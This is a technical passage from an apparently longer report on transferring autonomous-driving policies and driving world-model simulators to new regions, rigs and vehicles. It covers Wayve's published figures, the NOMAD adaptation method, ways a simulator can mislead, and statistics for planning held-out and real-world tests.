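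Freezing the original weights offered no protection because every group used the same adapters. The company could instead keep a separate adapter for London and switch it off in Boston, which would restore the original model exactly, but it would then have two versions to test and maintain.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues found no update that measurably improved on the original policy in closed loop. On a larger set of 630 scenes, every final version they tested scored lower than the original. The decline often didn't show up in path error. For the other policy, PlanTF, 6 of 12 updated versions had lower path error than the original, but all 12 scored lower in closed loop.

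The study grouped scenes by type, not by city, and much of the new data resembled what the policies had already trained on, so the policies had little to gain from it. Fine-tuning for a new country should bring larger benefits. It could still worsen performance in the old domain, and a company adapting its policy to London wouldn't notice this if it tested only there.

### Wayve in the United States and Germany

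Wayve has published the most prominent figures on how much local data a driving policy needs. In late 2024, it took a policy trained in the United Kingdom to the United States. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, which reprints the captions of Wayve's charts, reports that performance was poor at first and improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data, and that a further 400 hours brought a 40-fold gain.

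| Change | New local data | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK to US | 100 hours | 5-fold | First US drives |
| UK to US | 500 hours | 40-fold | Probably first US drives |
| UK and US to Germany | None | 3-fold | First US drives |
| New vehicle platform | 100 hours | 8-fold | Probably the same vehicle before training |

James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that Wayve collected the 500 hours of data over eight weeks and that the policy was then approaching its UK performance. According to the chart caption in EV Magazine, the policy matched its UK performance.

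Neither account defines performance. According to the captions, Wayve used several measures, including loss (the error on the training objective) for the benefit of mixing countries, and pass rates for skills such as four-way stops. A loss would be unlikely to improve 40-fold. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, each doubling of the data cut a policy's path error by about 12 per cent, so five times as much data would cut it by about a quarter, whereas Wayve's figure apparently improved eightfold between 100 and 500 hours. Wayve's multiples are therefore probably based on the number of failures, perhaps measured as the distance between interventions by the safety driver.

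That kind of multiple depends heavily on the starting point. A car that needs help every 500 metres in its first week and every 20 kilometres after fine-tuning has improved 40-fold but still needs a safety driver. Wayve's figures are good evidence that a few hundred local hours can correct most of a policy's poor initial performance, but they don't show how good the resulting policy is.

The threefold gain on the first German drives is relative to the first American ones, and Wayve attributes it to more diverse training data. But both countries drive on the right, so the policy did not have to adapt to a new side of the road in Germany. The American data could therefore have helped because it resembled German driving, even if variety has no general benefit. The German routes may also have been easier, and the policy had more training data in total.

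*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the side of the road matters when a policy moves to a new city. A policy trained in Boston reached its goal in 42.3 per cent of Singapore scenes. Mirroring the Singapore map, so that traffic kept right, raised this only to 44.0 per cent. A policy trained in Singapore reached 55.5 per cent, so the side of the road explains about an eighth of the gap. When the policy moved from Singapore to Boston, mirroring closed less than a tenth of the gap.

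That weakens the argument that right-hand traffic alone produced the German gain. But the policy in that test used maps and object positions, while Wayve's uses cameras and has to recognise which side traffic drives on. Germany and the United States may also share other features that a mirrored map doesn't capture. Wayve could test these explanations by training three policies on the same number of hours, one from the UK, one from the US and one from an equal mix, and driving all three on the same German routes. If the American policy matched the mixed one, the similarity between the US and Germany would be enough to explain the result.

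Wayve's comparison of mixed and local training doesn't settle this either. James reports that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in every region more than training on local data alone did. The mixed set was presumably larger than any local set, so its size could explain some of the gain.

The published accounts don't specify whether the new vehicle's cameras, size or brakes differed from the old one's, so the eightfold gain could reflect a difference in any of these. Waabi reported a transfer between two lorries with no new data.

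### Ninety cities and Japan

In 2025 Wayve used one policy to drive in 90 cities in 90 days, without fine-tuning it for any region. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that 14 per cent of the cities (about 13) had no prior training data and 47 per cent (about 42) had only sparse data from partners, which leaves about 35 with more data. The test fleet had never operated in 62 per cent of the cities.

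The post reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas, but gives no figures for interventions, collisions or any other measure of quality. The average of about 110 hours per city would be enough to compare interventions in cities with no, sparse and plentiful local data, which would show how much local data matters across dozens of places. Wayve presumably has the intervention figures.

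Some of the unseen cities were also close to places Wayve knew well. Slides from Wayve list Minato as a city with no data, but it is a ward of Tokyo, where the company had a data-collection fleet. Varese in Italy, also on the slides, is a more convincing test.

Wayve's later figures for Japan have the same problem as the American ones. EVMagz reports that performance doubled within a month with 1 per cent local data, and UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) says the measure is Wayve's internal metric. Within three months, Wayve had a new global model with 2 per cent Japanese data. EVMagz reports gains for this model of up to 150 per cent in Britain, 190 per cent in Germany, 210 per cent in the United States and 275 per cent in Japan.

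Performance in Japan rose by 275 per cent, to 3.75 times its earlier level, while performance in Britain rose to 2.5 times. Japanese recordings can hardly explain most of the improvement in Britain, so other changes must have helped the new model too. If those changes helped equally in Japan, the Japanese data would account for a factor of only about 1.5. Japan also drives on the left, as Wayve's home market does. Neither article gives the size of the training set, so it is unclear how many hours the 1 and 2 per cent represent.

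By February 2026, Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, according to its release on the site of its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve calls this zero-shot driving, meaning without fine-tuning for the city. That definition still allows training data from the same city, and the policy had trained on data from over 70 countries. News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) reports test drives across 70 countries, which the release doesn't support.

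Outsiders have published impressions of Wayve's policy but apparently no measurements. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an engineering consultant, describes a ride near Stuttgart in which the system drove smoothly through narrow old streets and judged local right-of-way habits well. The ride is weak evidence of zero-shot transfer, because it took place on one dry morning and Wayve had been collecting German data for months. Dickmann describes the system as supervised Level 2+, in which a human driver remains responsible. California's public records won't supply the missing measurements, because companies don't have to report tests below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*.

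Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van in Japan by March 2028 but is still assessing it. Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that it is hard to see how the system makes decisions (*Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026).

### Adapting from a map instead of recordings

Local data need not include recordings of driving. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced NOMAD, which adapts a driving policy to a city using its lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density. It works with objects and maps rather than camera images.

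First, a policy learns to imitate drivers in the old city from 3,200 nuPlan scenes of nine seconds each. Next, a program takes segments of the new city's map, samples a traffic density, places vehicles on the lanes at speeds around 85 per cent of the limit, and gives each a goal further along the road. It makes eight versions of every segment, for a total of 25,600 scenes.

The policy then learns by self-play, driving every moving vehicle in these scenes at once and improving by trial and error. Each vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Training covers a billion steps and takes 72 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The researchers save versions of the policy during training and choose between them by success rate and realism.

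With this reward alone, a policy could learn to arrive on time by driving like no human. NOMAD therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the original policy π⁰, so that the new policy π maximises

J(π) = J_reward(π) − 0.08 · average of D(π⁰ ‖ π),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over actions a of π⁰(a) · log(π⁰(a)/π(a)). Suppose the original policy steers left or right with equal probability. If the new policy steers left 90 per cent of the time, the penalty term D is 0.51. At 99 per cent it is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the new policy gives up the other option. The policy can change its habits where the new map demands it, at a price.

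The table compares NOMAD with the original policy and with one trained to imitate 3,200 scenes from the new city. Success is the percentage of vehicles that reach their goal, and realism measures how closely the simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. The ranges cover the saved versions with the best trade-offs.

| Transfer | Success, zero-shot | Success, local imitation | Success, NOMAD | Realism, zero-shot | Realism, NOMAD |
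|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 42.3 | 55.5 | 87.3–94.3 | 0.680 | 0.757–0.770 |
| Singapore to Boston | 36.7 | 55.8 | 72.4–88.5 | 0.659 | 0.729–0.740 |
| Singapore to Pittsburgh | – | – | 79.6–86.2 | – | 0.719–0.730 |

A further test from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic drives on the right in both cities, brought similar gains. The paper's chart shows the zero-shot result for Pittsburgh well below NOMAD's. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. In the move from Boston to Singapore, off-road failures fell from 36.0 per cent of attempts to 0.9 per cent.

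Much of the improvement depended on having the new city's map. When Wang and colleagues ran the same self-play on Boston scenes and tested the policy in Singapore, it improved much less. Adding recorded Singapore driving to NOMAD's training brought only a modest further gain. For this kind of policy, a map provided most of the benefit of local recordings.

Some of the gain came from self-play repairing weaknesses that the imitation policies already had in their own cities, where they reached their goals only about 55 per cent of the time. The success rate is a poor measure of safety because it ignores collisions as long as the vehicle still arrives. The method also used a little local traffic data, since the researchers estimated densities and speed limits from nuPlan logs of the new city. A company could get both from public sources, and moderate errors in the density barely changed the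 results.

A camera-based policy must relearn more. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on SparseDrive, trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes. Its average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Adapting the policy while it was in use removed 10 to 36 per cent of the added error. The move itself probably caused only part of that added error, since Singapore's streets may be harder for any policy.

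### Fine-tuning a simulator

Wayve's multiples measure how well a policy drives, so they don't show how many hours of London data its world model needs. A policy that gives way too often in London is slow but fairly safe, whereas a simulator in which other drivers give way too often is dangerous because a reckless policy would pass its tests.

NOMAD comes closer to testing a simulator. Its policy controlled every moving vehicle, so it acted as an object-level simulator of Singapore traffic, and its realism score comes from a Waymo benchmark for simulated traffic. Replaying the recorded drivers' actions in NOMAD's format scored 0.806, and adaptation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the zero-shot policy's score and that reference.

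Self-play can't teach local driving customs, though. The vehicles start from habits recorded in Boston and learn to get past one another on Singapore's roads, but nothing in the reward favours the way Singaporeans do this. Wang and colleagues list driving culture among the method's limits. They found that independently trained copies cooperated as well with each other as with themselves, but all the copies started from the habits of Boston drivers.

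No published study seems to have fine-tuned a driving video model to a new region and compared the results for different amounts of local data. The closest evidence comes from the lidar model of Liu and colleagues and the intersection forecasts in *PhaseShift*. Both models predict geometry or movement, so neither has to reproduce the appearance of local objects such as British traffic lights.

Local data may be cheaper to collect for a video simulator than for a policy. A policy that imitates drivers needs recordings of good driving, but a simulator can also learn from bad driving, and needs some examples of it to simulate what other road users do. Ordinary London dashcam footage would therefore be useful if software can recover the camera's path from it.

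Forgetting would be harder to spot in a simulator than in a policy, which makes visible mistakes on the road when it loses its Boston skills. A simulator fine-tuned on London might still generate convincing Boston streets, but with pedestrians who step out as they do in London. Replaying Boston clips during fine-tuning should limit this. A country label like GAIA-2's might also help by letting one model learn separate behavior for each place, but nobody seems to have tested either remedy on a driving video model.

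## How untested transfer fails, and how to test it

A simulator trained on data from Boston can produce convincing clips of London, so a company may be tempted to use it there without testing it. Its errors tend to appear late in a clip, in how far objects move, or in how it ranks two driving policies, and someone watching a few clips is unlikely to notice them.

### Drift towards the training data

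A generated clip usually starts from real frames, which show the model the camera height, road width and building style. As the clip moves away from those frames, the model relies more on what it learned in training.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues included an early example among GenAD's failure cases. Their validation videos include a drive filmed from a double-decker bus, and the training videos contain nothing like it. GenAD kept the camera at the right height for the first four generated frames, or two seconds, but in the last two the camera sank towards the height of an ordinary car.

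If the simulated camera sank, a policy that judges distance by where a vehicle's wheels touch the road would get the distance wrong. Suppose the policy expects a camera 4 metres up with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, but the simulated camera has sunk to 1.5 metres. The wheels of a car 20 metres ahead then touch the road 75 pixels below the horizon. For a camera 4 metres up, that position corresponds to a distance of 53 metres, so the policy would brake far too late.

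A model's own mistakes also accumulate over longer videos. *HelloWorld* points out that a model trained to continue recorded video has to continue its own output during a simulation. *Orbis* (2025) reports that video from earlier driving models blurred as a turn went on, and the car then stopped too soon because the model couldn't recover from its own poor frames. In one example, the car simulated by a model called Vista halted within ten seconds. Turns are also scarce in some training data. Yang and colleagues estimated that 81 per cent of their YouTube footage shows driving straight ahead and less than 4 per cent shows left or right turns.

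Neither example shows how much faster a model drifts in an unfamiliar domain than in a familiar one. To measure this, a developer could compute FVD separately for successive parts of each clip, as the Orbis team did, and compare how quickly the score worsens in the two domains. A single score for the whole clip would hide much of the problem, since two-thirds of the generated frames in the bus example had the right camera height.

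### Convincing video with the wrong motion

A simulator should show a different future when the car brakes. Feng and Ao (2026), in *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene*, tested whether five published models do this. They needed real footage of manoeuvres the recorded car never made, and found two ways to get it from existing recordings.

To simulate a change of speed, they retimed the recording. A car at 10 metres per second reaches a point 10 metres ahead after one second, and a car at half that speed reaches it after two. The image and lidar scan recorded there show what the slower car would see after two seconds, except for moving objects. To simulate a sideways shift, they used the German dataset KITTI, whose car carried two cameras 0.54 metres apart. The right-hand camera recorded what the left-hand one would have seen if the car had been 0.54 metres further to the right.

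They call their measure the scene response:

α = Σ Δd̂·Δd / Σ (Δd)²,

where Δd is the real difference in distance to a point between two speeds, and Δd̂ is the difference in the model's videos. Suppose a parked car is 30 metres ahead. After two seconds, it is 10 metres away at 10 metres per second and 20 metres away at half that speed, so Δd is 10. If the model's two videos put it 12 and 14 metres away, Δd̂ is 2 and the response is 0.2. Real video scores about 0.7 instead of 1 because the software that estimates depth from images understates differences in distance.

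The table shows the results on KITTI. "Camera path" is the length of the path recovered from the generated video, divided by the correct length.

| Model | Camera path, half speed | Scene response, half speed | Camera path, 1.5 times speed | Scene response, 1.5 times speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivingWorld | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Vista | 0.53 | About 0 | 0.52 | About 0 |
| Epona | 1.18 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
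| GEM | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Orbis 2 | 1.42 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Real video | 1 | 0.64–0.73 | 1 | 0.66–0.71 |

At half speed, DrivingWorld's camera moved almost exactly the right distance, but the distance to the surroundings changed only about a quarter as much as in real video. In such a simulator, a policy that brakes for a parked car may end up almost as close to it as one that doesn't brake.

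The usual path score, used in OmniNWM's tests, misses this because it rescales the recovered path before comparing it with the requested one. Feng and Ao tested the score on real footage edited to show a known fraction of a speed change. As that fraction increased, the scene response rose in proportion and the error without rescaling fell from 4.6 to 0.5 metres, but the rescaled score didn't improve.

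The path score could also mislead a company that fine-tunes its simulator on London recordings. When Feng and Ao fine-tuned DrivingWorld and Orbis 2 on ordinary recordings, the score improved but the response to slowing down got worse. Fine-tuning on retimed recordings helped, but recovered at most half of the response seen in real video.

The models seem to take the motion from their recent frames and largely ignore the command. When Feng and Ao gave DrivingWorld real frames from the slower drive at every step, its response rose from 0.19 to 0.61, and it stayed at 0.61 when they replaced the slower command with the original speed. Such a model looks accurate whenever the command matches the recorded drive, as it does in many tests.

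Their repair needs no training. The model generates one video at the recorded speed, software moves its frames to the camera positions that the new plan requires, and the model fills the gaps. When the plan changed the speed, this raised the response by 0.11 to 0.24 compared with replaying the same video faster or slower.

Feng and Ao didn't compare familiar domains with unfamiliar ones, so their results don't show how much motion accuracy a model loses in transfer. Retiming also can't test how other drivers respond to the car, because it is valid only for stationary objects.

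### Rankings that change

A developer who uses a simulator to choose between two policies may need only the correct ranking, even if both scores are somewhat off. But the ranking can also change in unfamiliar conditions.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving policies on 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one also contains something the standard CARLA scenarios lack, such as a completely blocked road or an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. Each policy's combined score is the harmonic mean of its driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low. On the changed routes, the combined score fell by an average of 16.3 per cent and the success rate by 22.8 per cent.

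| Policy | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0 |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1 |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5 |
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1 |

PlanT 2.0 was the best policy on familiar routes but fell below TransFuser++ on the changed ones. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain the drop. It had apparently learned to steer around a particular arrangement of traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones from some roadworks but left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. Roadworks in another country could differ from the training data in a similar way.

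The loss depended heavily on the type of change. The four policies in the table lost an average of 53.6 per cent on routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road, and 33.6 per cent on routes with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around. They lost only 7.2 per cent when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, so a test set made up mostly of such cases would have made them look robust.

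The researchers drove each route three times, and the success rates of TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 on the changed routes were only three points apart, so their new order could be chance. PlanT 2.0's success rate fell by 27 points, which is too much to be chance. A rule-based driver that the researchers had adapted to the changed routes completed 95 per cent of them, so the routes were solvable. All the routes are in one simulated town, so the benchmark tests unfamiliar events but not new countries, cameras or vehicles.

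A world model can also rank policies in the wrong order. The best measurements of this come from robot arms. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies from the same 300 starting positions in a conventional simulator and in two world models. The paper's own world model ranked all eight correctly, and its success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 points on average. The other, a fine-tuned version of Wan2.2, underrated the strongest policies. The three best had success rates of 79, 82 and 85 per cent in the simulator but about 67, 69 and 67 per cent in this model, so a developer choosing by its scores would have passed over the best policy.

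Other world models make weak policies look better than they are. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports this for two models and notes that a world model trained mainly on successful attempts can keep predicting success when a policy strays from them. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared generated results with those of physical robots and found that competing world models also often overestimated success. Recorded driving consists almost entirely of trips without a crash, so a driving simulator may overrate a reckless policy for the same reason.

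A simulator's test results also depend on which policies are tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. PrimeSim's perfect ranking is therefore good evidence that it can rank those eight policies on those tasks, but weaker evidence that it can rank a new policy that behaves differently.

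### Shared blind spots

Companies often train the policy and the simulator on the same recordings. *Deep SPI* (2025) explains that a learned world model is reliable only on average over its training data, and can fail when a new policy departs from the behaviour that produced that data. If the recordings lack a local driving habit, the policy won't have learned to handle it and the simulator will rarely generate it.

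Suppose that at one in 50 London crossings, a pedestrian steps out expecting the car to stop, and the policy always fails to do so. A simulator trained on Boston generates this situation at only one crossing in 5,000. A thousand real crossings would produce about 20 failures. A thousand simulated ones would produce 0.2 on average, with an 82 per cent chance of none at all. It would take about 15,000 simulated crossings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the simulator never generates pedestrians who step out this way, no number of simulated crossings would reveal the problem.

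Simulators that reconstruct recorded drives are reliable only near the recorded path, so AlpaSim keeps the simulated car within 4 metres of it on each side, according to *Argus* (2026). Reconstructing a recorded London drive this way would show real London streets, but the company couldn't use it to test a policy that swerves further from the path. A generative world model will produce images for any path, without marking where they stop being reliable.

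### Driving systems on unfamiliar roads

The documented road cases concern driving policies, not simulators, but they show which local details are easy to miss.

Tesla released a limited version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, in China on 25 February 2025. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) reported that Chinese data laws had kept Tesla from training the system on data from its 2 million cars there. According to Automotive World's *Reports of Tesla FSD errors light up Chinese social media*, the car blogger Chen Zhen published footage of one test drive that led to seven fines. The car had used bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and driven straight ahead from turning lanes. Electrek described similar mistakes, though drivers were impressed by how natural the driving felt.

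A month earlier, Hetzner (2025) had already reported in *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* that Tesla was struggling with Chinese bus lanes. Traffic keeps right in both China and the United States, so the difficulty didn't come from a change in driving side.

The evidence comes from clips that drivers chose to publish, which probably overrepresent bad drives. There is no count of violations per kilometre or comparison with the same software in the United States. Some errors may have come from the navigation, which Electrek mentions sometimes placed the car in the wrong lane. But the accounts agree on the kind of mistake. The system apparently steered and braked well but hadn't learned the local lane rules.

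Waymo's recalls are weaker evidence about transfer. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes robotaxis that drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over vehicles entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

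*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) links the company's expansion to 15 American cities with many situations the cars weren't prepared for. The new cities may not be the cause, though, because closed lanes and police officers occur in every city, and a larger fleet meets more rare situations even on familiar streets. The recalls do show that an advanced simulator doesn't rule out such failures, since Waymo had announced its world model nine months earlier and called simulation one of the three pillars of its approach to safety.

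### Which domains to hold out

A geographic hold-out tests only a change of place. The company has to hold out places, sensor rigs and vehicles separately to find the cause of a failure, and together to find out how the simulator will do in the London van, where all three change.

| Held out of training | Likely causes of a failure |
|---|---|
| A region, with familiar rigs and vehicles | Signs, road layouts, driving habits |
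| A rig, with familiar regions and vehicles | Camera height, angle and lens, or lidar pattern |
| A vehicle, with familiar regions and rigs | Steering, braking and body movement |
| A region, a rig and a vehicle together | Any of these, or a combination |

A combined test is not enough because errors can cancel. Suppose the simulator takes speed and steering angle as inputs, and the company asks for the van at 10 metres per second with its wheels at 5 degrees. A model trained only on the car would probably turn the view as fast as the car turns, which is 59 per cent too fast for the van. Because the van's camera is higher, the road would also seem to pass at 14.7 metres per second. Together, these errors would produce a bend with a radius of about 45 metres, close to the van's true 49, but the van would seem to drive it at about one and a half times the correct speed.

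Holding out a rig means removing every recording made with it, in any city, from the training data. A company can test a new rig and a new vehicle separately, rather than only both together, if it has mounted the same rig on more than one vehicle or different rigs on the same vehicle.

To test whether a policy can cope with a held-out region such as London, the company should train the simulator, but not the policy, on data from that region. If neither has trained on London, a pass means little until real drives have confirmed that the simulator is realistic there.

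Some tests change the camera's viewpoint without new recordings. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tests whether policies trained on original nuScenes images can plan a path from versions re-rendered as if the camera were a metre higher, 0.7 metres lower, tilted, or moved a metre along its viewing direction. The extra metre is more than the 0.7-metre height difference between the company's car and van. However, the re-rendered images may contain flaws that affect a policy in ways a real camera wouldn't.

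The company should check motion as well as appearance in each held-out domain. Retiming needs only a recorded drive with camera images, lidar and vehicle positions, so a short set of London recordings would be enough to measure the scene response there. Feng and Ao used 59 to 256 starting points per model. The company should report the result next to the score for real video from the same domain, because the depth software may also do worse on unfamiliar streets.

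### How many tests each domain needs

If a policy fails a random test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after n passes, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which this probability is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
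|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose the company runs 300 tests, 290 in Boston and 10 in London, and sees no failures. The pooled result suggests a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, but the London tests alone are compatible with a rate of up to 26 per cent. A policy that fails one London test in ten on average would have a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten.

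To bound the failure rate at 1 per cent in each domain, the company needs 299 tests per domain without a failure, or 1,196 across the four held-out sets in the earlier table. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. To keep the chance that any of the four is wrong below 5 per cent, the company needs about 440 tests per domain without a failure. Three failures in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 2.6 per cent.

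These numbers apply only if the tests are independent and drawn at random from the conditions the vehicle will meet. Three hundred runs through one junction would be weak evidence of how the policy drives in the rest of London. The calculation also bounds only the policy's failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from its failure rate on the road.

### Comparing simulated and real results

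The direct way to check simulator results is to run the same tests in the simulator and on the road. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark of simulated intersections, notes that this is difficult because real traffic never repeats itself, staging it could endanger other road users, and a research policy needs a lot of engineering before it can control a real car.

One compromise is to use a small vehicle indoors. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi (2025) built a small vehicle with a real camera and lidar, and a digital copy of it, then tested two driving systems in pure simulation, on the real vehicle and in two intermediate setups. Pure simulation simplified the vehicle's dynamics and sensing. Mixing real and simulated elements made the sensing more realistic without making the tests less safe. Indoor tests can show whether a simulator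 handles a new vehicle, but they can't show how it handles London traffic.

A simulator that matches a policy's real-world pass rate may still not predict which scenarios the policy will fail. Suppose a policy passes 90 of 100 scenarios in the simulator and 90 of the same 100 on the road. If the two sets of ten failures were unrelated, they would share only one scenario on average, and the simulator would not help find the dangerous ones. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven robot world models with reference environments and found that a model could match the policies' success rates without reproducing how they fail or the conditions under which they start to fail. A simulator can also give different results on repeated runs of the same test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that this complicates any comparison with reality, so each simulated scenario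 needs several runs.

Researchers at NVIDIA have worked out how much real driving a simulator can replace. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with n scenarios that have both a real result F and a simulated result G, and k more scenarios with only a simulated result G′. They estimate average real performance as

(1/n) Σ (F − βG) + (1/k) Σ βG′,

where β is a weight that depends on how closely the two kinds of result agree. The second sum uses the cheap simulated tests, and the first corrects their average error. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ²·k/(k + n) times that of using the n real tests alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results.

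If ρ is 0.9 and there are far more simulated tests than real ones, the variance falls to 19 per cent of what it would be without a simulator, so 19 real tests are as informative as 100 would be on their own. If the correlation drops to 0.5 in London, the company needs 75 real tests for the same precision. A correlation measured in Boston therefore doesn't show how many real tests London requires. Even with a poor simulator, the estimate stays correct on average, but only if the company takes both the real and the simulated scenarios from London.

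Luo and colleagues used results from an autonomous vehicle simulator to help estimate real driving performance. They report consistently less uncertainty than with real tests alone, so the simulated and real results must have been correlated. An overall gain doesn't show whether that correlation holds in every region or for every vehicle.

In *X4Val*, a later study from the same group, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on American recordings and estimated its average path error in Germany. They trained a network to predict the path error from the camera image and the car's motion, first on the American test results and then on some of the German ones. They applied the network to 86,848 more German scenes on which they hadn't tested the policy, and used the German test results to correct the network's average error.

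This reduced the variance by 15 to 20 per cent compared with using the German test results alone, about the same benefit as running 18 to 25 per cent more German tests. Test results from the old country therefore helped somewhat, but they couldn't replace tests in the new one. The method also estimates only an average, so it gives little information about rare and dangerous failures. The study measured the policy's path error on recorded drives, so it doesn't show whether results in a simulator match those on German roads.

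Developers of driving world models publish much less. James gives no figures, overall or for any country or vehicle, to support Wayve's claim that GAIA-3's simulated tests match real driving, and Waymo's announcement has none either. A useful comparison would list the number of simulated and real tests in each domain, both pass rates, and how often the simulated and real results matched for the same scenario. Wayve and Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick, are working on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to validate the use of models such as GAIA-3 in safety evaluation. The project could supply such figures.
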